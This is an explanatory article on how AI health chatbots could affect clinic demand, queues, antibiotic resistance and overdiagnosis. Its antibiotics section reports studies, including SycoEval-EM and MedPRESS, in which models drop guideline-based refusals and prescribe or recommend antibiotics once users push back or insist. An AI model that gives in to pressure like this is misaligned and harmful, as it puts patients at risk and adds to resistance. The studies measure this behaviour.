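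The chatbot had no detectable effect on attendance. About 6.6% of patients missed their appointments, whether or not they got the link. If the chatbot had persuaded one in ten of its users to stay home, the rate of missed appointments would have been about 1.7 percentage points higher in the group that got the link, and an experiment this large would very probably have detected that.

But these patients had already booked and paid, and most had only a day to change their minds. The study couldn't show whether the chatbot leads people to seek care when they would otherwise have stayed home, and it may have missed the people easiest to reassure because they never booked. The result is therefore weak evidence about how someone at home with a tight chest would respond to the advice.

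Chen and colleagues also looked for effects on later demand. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but this difference was only marginally significant and was not significant under a stricter test. From October to December, they made about as many visits as the other patients. Total spending didn't change significantly either, because doctors prescribed fewer drugs but ordered more tests. A hospital that counted only visits would not have detected the chatbot's effect on consultations.

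### What happened with NHS 111 and telehealth

Health systems have tried before to reduce visits by making advice easier to get. England's NHS 111 line was meant to relieve pressure on emergency services. Its call handlers, who are not clinicians, read questions from a program called NHS Pathways, so the line is fairly similar to a symptom checker.

*Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner et al., 2013) compared four areas that piloted NHS 111, a phone line for urgent care, with three that didn't, using three years of records on a population of 3.6 million. The pilots handled more than 277,000 triaged calls in their first year and sent over half to primary or urgent care, according to BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013). Calls to NHS Direct, the older line staffed by nurses, fell by almost 20%.

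NHS 111 did not reduce demand on emergency services. The Conversation's *NHS 111 led to an increase in ambulance call outs* reports that ambulance incidents rose by just under 3%, or 24 for every 1,000 calls that NHS 111 directed. That would mean 14,500 more incidents a year for an ambulance service that has 500,000. Digital Health's *NHS 111 increased ambulance call-outs* adds that attendances at emergency departments didn't fall, and that the research team thought such a service might create demand. Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers* puts the rise in overall activity, which includes more than ambulances, at between 4.7% and 12% a month.

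These results suggest that chatbots could increase emergency use, but they are not enough to predict that it will happen. NHS 111 staff can send an ambulance, whereas a chatbot user has to call one, and only 12% of users of Symptomate's chatbot who were advised to call said they would. The study also covered only the first year in four places, and some of the additional ambulances may have gone to people who needed them and would otherwise have waited. Still, a service designed to reduce emergency use increased it, and obviously bad advice was not necessary for that to happen.

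American telehealth companies, which let patients talk to a doctor by phone or video, made a similar promise. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood et al., 2017) tested it using more than 300,000 patients' insurance claims from 2011 to 2013, focusing on acute respiratory illnesses such as colds and sinus infections. An estimated 12% of the virtual visits replaced a visit to another provider, and the other 88% were additional visits. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth user.

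The spending rose even though each virtual visit was cheap. Suppose a virtual visit costs $50 and an office visit $100. If 12 of every 100 virtual visits replace office visits, the 100 visits cost $5,000 and save $1,200. Half would have to replace office visits to break even.

The 12% may be unusually low. *The Current State of Telehealth Evidence* (2018) reports estimates from 12% to 85% for the share of such visits that replace in-person care. Even a figure near the middle of that range would mean that many people sought care for minor illnesses they would have left untreated before care became easy to get.

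Chatbots are even easier to consult than telehealth doctors, since they're free and available at any hour. But every new telehealth visit used a doctor's time, whereas a chatbot consultation adds to demand for care only when the user goes on to see a clinician. The telehealth result is therefore good evidence that people will ask chatbots questions they used to keep to themselves, but much weaker evidence that chatbots will increase demand for appointments.

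### How a few extra visits become a long queue

A rise of a few percent in demand can double the wait if a clinic has little spare time. The simplest model of a queue, in which one doctor sees patients one at a time, shows why. Patients arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and the doctor can treat *μ* per hour on average, though some take longer than others. The *utilization*, *ρ* = *λ*/*μ*, is the share of the time the doctor is busy.

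Over a long period, the number of patients present must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 about as often as it falls back. So *λ* times the probability of *n* patients equals *μ* times the probability of *n* + 1, which makes each additional patient *ρ* times as likely as the one before. The probability of having exactly *n* patients is then (1 − *ρ*)*ρ*ⁿ, and the average number is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

As utilization approaches 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the queue explodes. The table assumes that a consultation takes 15 minutes on average.

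| Utilization | Patients present | Average time from arrival to leaving | Total delay that one more patient causes others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1¼ hours | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 2½ hours | 22½ hours |
| 95% | 19 | 5 hours | 95 hours |

When a clinic goes from 90% to 95% of capacity, it has only 5.6% more patients arriving, but the average number present more than doubles, from 9 to 19. A 2.9% rise in arrivals, like the rise in ambulance incidents in the NHS 111 pilots, would take a clinic at 90% of capacity from 9 patients to about 12.5. With a 12% rise, patients would arrive faster than the doctor could treat them, and the queue would keep growing until some gave up.

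The last column shows how much one more visit adds to other patients' total waiting time, which is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)² times the length of a consultation. At 95% utilization, one more patient adds 95 hours, spread thinly over everyone who arrives before the doctor catches up. At 50%, one more patient adds half an hour. An unneeded visit can therefore add almost 200 times as much waiting in a crowded clinic as in a quiet one.

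If a chatbot instead reassured enough people to cut arrivals at a crowded clinic by about 5%, the number waiting would fall from 19 to 9. The harm from sending in too many people and the benefit from safely keeping them home are both greatest when a health system is close to its limit.

Real emergency departments have many doctors, call in extra staff and lose patients who get tired of waiting, so the effects would be smaller than the model's figures. A queue also takes days or weeks of sustained high demand to reach these averages. The model probably best fits a small rural hospital with one doctor on duty at night. Users in underserved rural communities send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week, according to OpenAI figures reported by Axios.

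### When everyone asks at once

The model assumes that patients arrive independently, but sometimes they don't. An outbreak can make thousands of people ask about the same symptom in the same week, as England's strep A surge did. News can have the same effect even when no more people are ill. For instance, after a celebrity dies of a heart attack, people may worry about twinges they would normally ignore. If a large share of them ask the same chatbot, its threshold for advising people to seek care largely determines how many do. A chatbot that gave measured advice in such a week would be very useful because, unlike a telephone line, it could answer every worried parent at once.

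An update to a chatbot's model could cause a surge in emergency department visits with no apparent explanation. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day at 90% utilization, and 1,500 people in the area ask a chatbot about symptoms each day. After an update, the chatbot tells an additional 3% of them, or 45 people, to go to the emergency department. If a quarter of those 45 go when they would otherwise have stayed home, the department sees about 11 more patients a day, and its utilization rises to 95%.

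The staff would have trouble identifying the cause. Daily arrivals at a department of that size vary by about 14 patients by chance alone, so 11 more would look like an ordinary busy day. After a month the average would clearly be higher, but flu or the weather would be the obvious explanations. The figure of a quarter is close to what Symptomate's chatbot users said they would do, but the other inputs are guesses. An update could just as easily reduce arrivals by 11 patients a day.

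### Who waits longer

Emergency departments treat the sickest patients first, which protects those patients from most of the added delay. In the simple model, if urgent patients take up 20% of the doctor's time and the doctor drops everything else when one arrives, their average stay is about 19 minutes whether total utilization is 90% or 95%. The average stay for everyone else rises from about 3 hours to more than 6. Even if the department classed all the new arrivals as urgent, because chest tightness looks urgent until a test rules out a heart attack, the average stay for urgent patients would rise only to 20 minutes.

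The harm from waiting falls mainly on people whose problem doesn't look urgent. Most will only be bored and uncomfortable, but some have a serious illness that the staff haven't recognized. An elderly patient who feels vaguely unwell, for example, may turn out to have a blood infection. A delay of a few hours can seriously harm that patient, and people who give up and go home too soon are also at risk.

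Family doctors usually don't sort patients this way. Appointments tend to go to whoever asks first, so a person whom a chatbot has told to see a doctor takes a slot from someone who was slower to book. The person who gets the slot is likely to be richer, better educated and younger than the one who misses out. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income Americans, and that 44% of college graduates do, compared with 23% of people who never went beyond high school. Chatbot use is lowest among older people, who have the greatest need for doctors. In Sichuan, too, the patients who used the chatbot were younger and more often employed than those who ignored the link.

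Chatbots could free up appointments for older and poorer patients if they reassured enough young, well-off people who would otherwise have booked. Users who can't afford a doctor are unlikely to book many more appointments, whatever the chatbot recommends.

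## Antibiotics: from advice to resistance

Antibiotic resistance can outlast the prescriptions that caused it by decades, whereas crowded waiting rooms clear within days or weeks once demand falls. Resistance is also a clear example of the external cost in the earlier threshold model. AI advice can lead to antibiotic use when people treat themselves, when they ask a doctor for the drug, or when an AI tool advises or replaces the doctor. Limited evidence suggests that chatbots recommend antibiotics for colds and similar infections less often than doctors prescribe them, at least when the user doesn't argue.

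### How antibiotic use breeds resistance

A few of the bacteria in a person's body may have a mutation, or a gene picked up from other bacteria, that lets them survive a particular antibiotic. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 is resistant and a course of the drug kills 99.9% of the others. Out of every 10,000, the resistant one and about ten of the others survive, so the resistant share rises from 0.01% to about 9%. The resistant bacterium was there before the treatment, and the drug removed nearly all of its competitors.

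Antibiotics also affect the harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, which can later pass resistance genes to dangerous species or spread to other people. An antibiotic taken for a cold therefore selects for resistance even though there is no bacterial infection to treat.

Some of the harm from antibiotic resistance falls on the person who takes the drug, because they are more likely to carry resistant bacteria for the next few months. Most of it falls on other people who may someday need the drug to work. *How to Mitigate Community Harms of Antibacterial Resistance With Patient-Centered Care* (Modlin, 2024) treats this as an ethical problem for doctors who can't tell whether an infection is bacterial. An antibiotic may help their patient, but prescribing one in every such case makes infections harder to treat for the community.

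How resistance responds to total use is less obvious. In a simple model, let *x* be the number of people carrying a resistant strain for each person carrying a susceptible one. Antibiotic use *u* makes *x* grow, while resistance usually slows bacteria down a little, which makes *x* shrink. The growth rate of *x* is then

*au* − *c*

where *a* is how strongly use favors the resistant strain and *c* is the handicap that resistance imposes on it. Suppose *au* is 12% a year and *c* is 2%. Resistance then grows by 10% a year, and *x* doubles in about 7 years. If everyone used half as many antibiotics, *x* would still double, but in 17 years. If everyone stopped completely, it would take 35 years to fall by half.

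Cutting antibiotic use has sometimes lowered resistance within a few years, but not always. In Finland, resistance to erythromycin in group A streptococcus fell by about half within several years after doctors cut their use of erythromycin and similar drugs in the early 1990s. In Britain, resistance to sulfonamides in the gut bacterium *E. coli* stayed about as common through the 1990s even though doctors had almost stopped prescribing these drugs. One likely reason is that the resistance genes often sat next to genes for resistance to other drugs that doctors were still using.

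*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking hospital programs that limit unnecessary antibiotics to fewer resistant infections. But resistance is generally much easier to slow than to reverse, so a few years of extra antibiotic use could do damage that cutting back later wouldn't undo.

### How many prescriptions are unnecessary, and how many people die

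The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that at least 28% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions are unnecessary, based on data from 2010 to 2015. A newer study of more than 37.5 million people from 2017 to 2021 found that one in four prescriptions went to patients with conditions that antibiotics can't treat, according to Laboratory Equipment. Trilliant Health's *Antibiotic Overprescribing Remains High in Certain Provider Types, Care Settings and Regions* reports that American pharmacies dispensed 236.4 million antibiotic prescriptions in 2022. If a quarter of those were unnecessary, that's about 59 million unnecessary courses in a year, nearly all of them prescribed without AI involvement.

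*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimates of deaths, including an estimated 1.14 million people in 2021 who would have lived if ordinary drugs had worked against their resistant infections. The often-quoted figure of 4.71 million also includes people with resistant infections who might have died even if the bacteria had been susceptible. By 2050, the smaller figure could reach 1.91 million a year, with about two-thirds of the deaths among people aged 70 or older.

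Too little treatment can also kill. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Advice that discouraged antibiotics everywhere could therefore do great harm, especially in poor countries.

These figures don't measure the harm from one additional course. Dividing deaths by prescriptions would give an average, but a week of an old, narrow-spectrum drug for a sore throat probably does much less damage than a week of a last-resort drug in a hospital.

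### When people treat themselves

In many countries, people can buy antibiotics without a prescription. Even where they can't, many keep leftover pills from an earlier illness. Someone with a sore throat and half a packet of amoxicillin at home may get their only medical opinion from a chatbot.

The most relevant study is *Clinical Safety of AI-Generated Antibiotic Prescribing Advice*, a May 2026 preprint that tested five models on 1,000 simulated viral infections. The researchers first presented each case as a standard medical question. If the model refused antibiotics, they tried again with a prompt containing misinformation.

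- In 76.2% of cases, the model followed the guidelines and refused both times.
- In 6.6%, it recommended an antibiotic without any pressure.
- In 17.3%, it refused at first but gave in to the misinformation.

The models initially refused to recommend antibiotics about 93% of the time, but they reversed nearly one in five of those refusals when the user pushed back in a second prompt. Some models reversed more often than others. If every user pushed back, the models would end up recommending antibiotics in about 24% of conversations instead of 7%.

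Many of the wrong recommendations were for broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and so select for resistance in more of them. Most responses correctly explained that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Fewer advised seeing a doctor, and hardly any warned against self-medication, a warning that matters most to people who already have the pills.

An older study also found that models neglected resistance. In *Large language models as information providers for appropriate antimicrobial use*, Di Pumpo, Gualano and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate models' answers to 16 scenarios. The median score for addressing resistance was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible. The models were versions available in April 2024, such as ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.0, so current chatbots may do much better. The omission also matters less for a cold, because a chatbot that convinces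 someone an antibiotic won't help them has little need to add that taking it would also harm other people through resistance.

### A million conversations about viral infections

Suppose a million people with viral infections ask chatbots what to do, and the preprint's results apply to them. Without any pushback, 66,000 would get a recommendation to take an antibiotic. If one in ten of them took a course as a result, that would be 6,600 unnecessary courses. One in ten is a guess, and the share would be higher where antibiotics are easy to buy. At this rate, it would take about 9 billion such conversations a year to match the roughly 59 million unnecessary courses that Americans already get.

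For comparison, *Fewer Antibiotics Prescribed for Patients with Viral Diagnoses Post-Pandemic* (Bartelt, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports how often American clinicians prescribed antibiotics from May 2023 to December 2025, based on records from a large database run by Epic, a medical-software company.

| Who gave the advice, and for what | Antibiotics per million cases |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, influenza | 58,000 |
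| Five models, viral infections, no pushback | 66,000 |
| Clinicians, common cold | 117,000 |
| Clinicians, upper respiratory infection | 169,000 |
| Five models, viral infections, every user pushes back | 239,000 |
| Clinicians, acute bronchitis | 646,000 |

About 90% of acute bronchitis is viral, according to *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, and British guidelines advise against antibiotics for it. American clinicians still prescribed them in nearly two-thirds of cases.

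The comparison is rough. The clinicians' figures are for prescriptions, while the models' are for recommendations. Every simulated infection was viral by design, but a doctor with a coughing patient often can't be sure the infection is viral. Clinicians' diagnoses may also depend on what they want to prescribe. A doctor who has decided to give an antibiotic for a bad cold may record it as sinusitis, for which Bartelt and colleagues found a prescribing rate of 89%. If that happens often, the figures for colds make clinicians look more careful than they are.

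Because clinicians prescribe antibiotics so often, a chatbot's effect on visits could matter more than its advice about antibiotics. If 17% of visits for upper respiratory infections end in an antibiotic prescription, avoiding 39,000 visits would prevent about 6,600 courses. So if everyone in the example had such an infection, the chatbot would reduce antibiotic use overall if it led at least 4% of them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made.

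The same reasoning makes over-triage more worrying. With the inputs used earlier, a false-alarm rate of 65% added about 237,000 unneeded visits per million conversations. If all those visits were for upper respiratory infections, they would lead to about 40,000 antibiotic courses, six times as many as the direct recommendations would. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, the extra visits would lead to only about 1,500 courses. These figures are probably too high, because people who go only on a chatbot's advice may have milder symptoms and be less likely to want an antibiotic. But a chatbot that never mentioned antibiotics could still increase their use by sending people with colds to the doctor.

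### When patients ask their doctor

*Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing* cites several studies showing that a patient's expectation of an antibiotic makes a doctor more likely to prescribe one. Doctors sometimes prescribe to avoid a conflict or keep a good relationship with the patient, even when they see no medical need.

A cold clears up in about a week whatever the patient takes, so someone who took an antibiotic may credit the drug and expect another one for the next cold. A single bad recommendation from a chatbot could therefore lead to several unneeded courses over the following years.

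In *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Antibiotic Prescribing Practices Among Physicians*, a survey of 487 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 53% said they felt pressured when a patient expected an antibiotic. About 64% thought patients who didn't get one would feel their illness wasn't being taken seriously, and 23% said they were more likely to prescribe when they were busy, to relieve the patient's worry quickly. If other doctors behave similarly, a chatbot that crowds clinics with unneeded visits could also raise the share of visits that end in an antibiotic prescription.

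Doctors in the Canadian walk-in clinics described in *Designed for simplicity, used for complexity* also struggled to refuse antibiotics when patients arrived convinced they needed them. One doctor saw three siblings together, all with the same viral illness, and used the extra time to explain to their parents why antibiotics wouldn't help.

A dentist interviewed for *Assessment of antibiotic prescribing patterns and antimicrobial resistance awareness among dentists* described patients who request specific antibiotics they found on Google, YouTube or social media. A chatbot could make such requests more persuasive by naming a drug, giving a dose and explaining how both fit the patient's symptoms. There seems to be no study of whether patients who consult a chatbot ask for antibiotics more often, or whether doctors are more likely to agree.

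### When the patient argues with an AI doctor

Patients who want antibiotics can also pressure an AI prescriber. This matters more as AI starts to issue prescriptions itself, which state pilot programs in Utah already allow for some drugs. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while another model played a patient who kept insisting after being refused. In one scenario, a 35-year-old with eight days of facial pain and congestion wanted antibiotics for what was probably viral sinusitis. The doctor models had instructions to follow the guidelines, which reserve antibiotics for infections that are severe, last at least ten days, or get worse again after improving.

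Over ten exchanges, the models agreed to prescribe in 37.9% of the conversations, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 60% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 every time. Whether the patient expressed fear, cited a supposed medical article or just kept insisting made little difference across the study's scenarios. Each model had only 25 conversations about sinusitis, but a gap between 0% and 100% is far too large to be chance.

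These rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, because a patient in a video call or a clinic might not insist through ten rounds. Peng and colleagues also didn't test human doctors under the same pressure. Given how often American clinicians prescribe antibiotics for sinusitis, some of the models might well have done better than the doctors.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found the same weakness when it put 20 models through 600 five-turn conversations, some with patients who demanded medication. Models often moved toward unsafe agreement as the pressure continued. Instructions not to give in helped several models but didn't solve the problem.

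Differences in how readily models prescribe antibiotics may matter more for population-scale harm than the average across models. If patients can choose among AI prescribers, those who want antibiotics may choose the one most likely to prescribe them. A company would then have a commercial reason not to make its model stricter. Human doctors face the same temptation, but patients can switch between chatbots more easily, trying as many as five in an evening.

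### When AI advises the prescriber

AI tools that advise clinicians look better than these tests of persistent patients suggest. In *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) gave 24 written cases to six models and four general practitioners, one each from Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. Half the patients needed an antibiotic. The table compares each doctor's answers with their own country's guidelines, and the models' answers with the guidelines of two countries.

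| Correct answers | Four doctors | Six models, US guidelines | Six models, Norwegian guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to prescribe | 83–92% | 88–100% | 92–96% |
| Which antibiotic | 58–92% | 50–100% | 50–67% |
| Dose and duration | 50–75% | 0–75% | 0–17% |

The models did at least as well as the doctors at deciding whether to prescribe, the decision that most affects unneeded antibiotic use. The doctors got 20 to 22 of the 24 cases right and the models 21 to 24, but 24 cases are too few to show that either group is better. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

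The models did much worse on the details, especially for Norway. National guidelines reflect which bacteria are resistant locally, so the right drug can differ between Chicago and Bergen. Nguyen, Amin and colleagues don't report whether the wrong choices were broader-spectrum than necessary.

Giving a model the local guidelines can improve its antibiotic advice. Researchers at Oxford built a chatbot that looks up the relevant section of a hospital's guidelines before it answers. According to EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise*, the chatbot substantially outperformed a more advanced general model, which gave fully correct answers only 46% of the time when asked for locally relevant advice. A model running on the hospital's own computers without the guidelines gave fully correct answers 11% of the time.

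Antonie and colleagues tested whether a model chooses broader-spectrum drugs than doctors do. Using the records of 493 patients admitted to a Bucharest hospital from 2020 to 2024, they asked an OpenAI model which antibiotics it would have started in the first 24 hours. The model also received local resistance data. It gave its answers after the patients had been treated, so they did not affect care.

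The model recommended at least one of three types of broad-spectrum drug for 39.6% of patients, while the doctors had prescribed one for 58.6%. In 4.9% of cases, the model's recommendations broke the team's rules on when such drugs are justified, compared with 17.0% for the doctors' prescriptions.

Narrower treatment is only worthwhile if it still kills the bacteria. Among the 158 patients whose lab results allowed a check, the model's choice would have worked against the main bacterium in 70% of cases, compared with 61% for the doctors' choice. This result is encouraging, but those patients may not be typical, and the study can't show whether anyone would have recovered faster. Some of the doctors' caution is also reasonable, because a patient with a severe infection can die if the first antibiotic is the wrong one.

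The study also can't show whether the model would reduce the number of people who get antibiotics. It included only the 493 patients whom doctors had given antibiotics and left out 262 others who had received none in the first day. The model recommended no antibiotic for five of the 493, but the study didn't measure how many of the 262 it would have treated. If it had recommended antibiotics for even a small share of them, the total number of patients treated could have risen.

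Together, these studies don't show that AI consistently favors broad-spectrum drugs. In Bucharest, the model had detailed records and local data, and its recommendations were more restrained than the doctors'. In the preprint on viral infections, many of the unwarranted recommendations were for broad-spectrum drugs. Better information may explain some of the difference, but the patients, models and questions also differed.

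*Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (AlGain, Marra and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies up to October 2024 and found that language models made many errors and sometimes recommended too much treatment. Older software did better. In two randomized trials, prompts in hospital ordering systems cut the use of broader-spectrum antibiotics by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary infections, with no significant difference in safety. The trials show that computer advice can change what doctors prescribe, though they didn't test chatbots.

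Whether a chatbot's wrong advice leads to a bad prescription may depend partly on whether the doctor notices the mistake. *A Theoretical Framework for Shared Reasoning Fragility in Clinician-Chatbot Interactions* (Giacobbe, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which ChatGPT recommended continuing an antibiotic because it covered skin and lung infections well. An infectious-disease specialist would have known that it wasn't the best drug for the bacterium in the patient's blood, but another doctor might have found the explanation convincing. The case is an illustration, and the paper has no data on how often this happens.

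### Whether chatbots could reduce antibiotic use

Unlike a busy doctor, a chatbot has time to explain why an antibiotic won't help. It can answer follow-up questions at any hour, describe how long a cough normally lasts and list the signs that a patient should see a doctor. In the Saudi survey, 86% of physicians thought that educating patients about antibiotics would affect what those patients expected at later visits.

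Another point in the chatbot's favor is that far more people get the right advice than the wrong advice. In the example of a million conversations, it wrongly tells 66,000 people that they need an antibiotic and correctly tells 934,000 that they don't. Suppose that half of each group see a doctor anyway and that doctors would normally prescribe antibiotics to 17% of them. If the wrong advice doubled that rate for the first group, it would add about 5,600 courses. The right advice would cancel this out if it lowered the rate for the second group from 17% to 15.8%.

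It is unknown whether it would do even that, since there seems to be no trial of a chatbot's effect on demand for antibiotics. The closest evidence is a trial with 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* says the team compared a chatbot with written public-health materials and gave both groups at least three minutes with them. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that both increased parents' intention to vaccinate at first. After 45 days, only the written materials still had an effect on intentions, and neither had increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

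That result is discouraging, but antibiotics may be an easier case. Vaccinating a child requires making and keeping an appointment, while someone with a cold only has to wait a week. The explanation also comes when the person is ill and deciding what to do, so its effect doesn't have to last 45 days. In the Sichuan hospital experiment, doctors prescribed fewer drugs to patients who had received the chatbot link, although this result covers all drugs, not antibiotics specifically.

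A chatbot that discourages antibiotics also has to recognize the people who need them. The preprint tested only viral infections, so a model that advised everyone against antibiotics would have had a perfect score, even though it would have given the same advice to people with bacterial pneumonia, who need them.

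## How overdiagnosis arises and how it is counted

A cancer diagnosis lasts for life, even if the cancer would never have caused any trouble. A striking case of overdiagnosis occurred in South Korea, where ultrasound scans of the neck became a popular addition to health checks. Thyroid cancer diagnoses rose tenfold in 13 years, while deaths from the disease barely changed.

### Real disease that does no harm

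Many people have small cancers that never grow enough to matter. According to *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026), autopsies find small papillary cancers, the most common type of thyroid cancer, in about 10% of people, who died without knowing they had them. Thyroid cancer kills fewer than one person in 100,000 each year, so for each person who dies of it in a given year, perhaps 10,000 others have a small one. Doctors find more of these small cancers the harder they look.

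A false positive is an alarm about a disease the person doesn't have. Further tests usually reveal the error, but an overdiagnosed cancer is real, so a biopsy confirms it. More accurate tests therefore reduce false positives without reducing overdiagnosis, and a sharper scanner that shows smaller tumors will probably increase it. Positive predictive value doesn't reveal overdiagnosis either, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct result, so a screening test could have a positive predictive value of 100% and still harm most of the people it diagnoses.

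Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed. As Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a harmless cancer looks the same at diagnosis as one that will later cause symptoms, so doctors manage both the same way. It's usually no clearer afterwards, because if a patient is well ten years after surgery, either the surgery cured them or they never needed it. Most patients will believe it cured them, so they are grateful and very few complain.

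The harm comes mainly from treatment, which can't help these patients but can still have side effects. Even without treatment, the diagnosis can cause years of anxiety and make it harder to get life or health insurance.

### Why survival figures mislead

Screening can greatly raise five-year survival (the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis) without lengthening anyone's life. Supporters of screening often cite this figure.

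One reason is *lead time*, the time between the day screening finds a cancer and the day symptoms would have revealed it. Suppose a woman will die of cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, she survives three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 60, she survives ten years and counts as a five-year survivor, but she still dies at 70.

*Length bias* arises because slow-growing cancers stay detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. Suppose 100 fast and 100 slow cancers become detectable each year, and the fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after ten. On any day, a scan could find 100 fast cancers and 1,000 slow ones. About 91% of the cancers found by screening would be slow, compared with half of those that doctors diagnose from symptoms. Patients diagnosed by screening would live longer even if early treatment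 did nothing for them.

Overdiagnosis distorts survival rates even more. If 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 of them survive for five years, the five-year survival rate is 50%. If doctors also diagnose 900 people with harmless cancers, the rate rises to 95%, even though the same 50 people still die.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) report in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* that five-year survival among people whose thyroid cancer had not spread to distant organs was slightly higher than in the general population. They attribute this to the fact that people who get screened tend to be healthier than average.

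Deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population are a better measure, because that denominator doesn't depend on how many people get a diagnosis.

### Counting the excess

Nobody can tell which people were overdiagnosed, so researchers look for excess cancer diagnoses by comparing groups. The best evidence comes from randomized trials that invite only one group to screening, then stop screening and keep tracking diagnoses in both groups. The screened group has more diagnoses at first because screening finds cancers early. It then has fewer new diagnoses for a while because doctors have already found some of the cancers that would have appeared then. Any excess in total diagnoses that remains after the longest lead time has passed is overdiagnosis.

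Suppose that the two groups are the same size, and that they end up with 1,000 and 900 cancers. Screening found 500 of the 1,000. The excess is 100 cancers, but the percentage of overdiagnosis depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Cancers | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 500 | 20% |
| All cancers in the screened group | 1,000 | 10% |
| All cancers in the unscreened group | 900 | 11% |

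All of these figures are correct. Someone whose screening test has just found a cancer would want to know the 20%, but someone deciding whether to have the test would want to know the excess as a share of everyone invited. If each group had 50,000 people, that would be 1 in 500.

The denominator makes an even bigger difference in a British trial that invited men to a single PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the trial in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*. After 15 years, doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 7.08% of the invited men and 6.94% of those not invited. The excess is about 12% of the cancers that the screening test found, but only 2% of all the cancers diagnosed. It amounts to about one extra diagnosis per 700 men invited, and it could be due to chance,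 since the 95% confidence interval for the 12% runs from 0% to 27%.

The trial also shows why follow-up has to be long. The excess was about 80% of screen-detected cancers after 5 years and about 40% after 10. Stopping the count then would have meant mistaking a lot of early detection for overdiagnosis. The excess may still be shrinking after 15 years.

Even a long trial can misestimate overdiagnosis for other reasons. An estimated 10% to 15% of the men in the British control group had PSA tests anyway during the first ten years, which could hide some overdiagnosis. Brentnall and colleagues calculate that correcting for this might raise the estimate from 12% to 20% in an extreme case. Some breast-screening trials offered screening to the control group at the end, and *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* cites a review that found no sign of overdiagnosis in those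 trials. But the late screening would also find harmless cancers in the control group, so this result would be expected even if overdiagnosis were common. Medical practice also changes while a trial runs. Many doctors now use MRI scans to decide which men need a biopsy, and this finds fewer harmless prostate cancers.

The main alternative is to compare cancer rates in whole populations, either before and after screening began or between regions with and without it. This is faster and reflects ordinary care, but researchers have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening. They also have to correct for lead time, and this correction can change the estimate substantially. In Italian breast screening, the excess was 36.2% before the correction and 4.6% after it, according to *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography*.

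The correction depends on an estimate of how much earlier screening finds cancers than they would otherwise be found. If the estimate is too high, the correction removes real overdiagnosis along with the early detection, and if it is too low, early detection gets counted as overdiagnosis.

### Estimates for breast and prostate screening

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from zero to 54%, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*. Studies that use statistical models to correct for lead time consistently estimate less than 5%, while observational studies estimate 22% to 54%. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) found 35% from a simple comparison of areas with and without screening. *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* shows that the same Swedish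 dataset gives an excess of 54% with a crude adjustment for lead time and 39% with a more careful one, without presenting either figure as correct.

These estimates are all at least ten years old. Overdiagnosis in breast screening is probably real, because an excess of cancers remained after many years in the trials that never offered screening to the control group. But the highest figures probably include many cancers that screening only detected earlier, so anyone who quotes 50% without explaining the method is likely to be exaggerating.

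Much of the disagreement about overdiagnosis in prostate screening is about length of follow-up and age. A trial in several European countries randomized about 162,000 men. After nine years, 8.2% of the men invited to screening had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 4.8% of the others, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. That excess of about 70% had fallen to 30% after 23 years, and it could fall further because the typical man in a recent analysis had been followed for only eight years after his last test. In the Finnish part of the trial, estimates ranged from 2.3% to 15.4% depending on when the men were born, and *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* rates that evidence as very uncertain.

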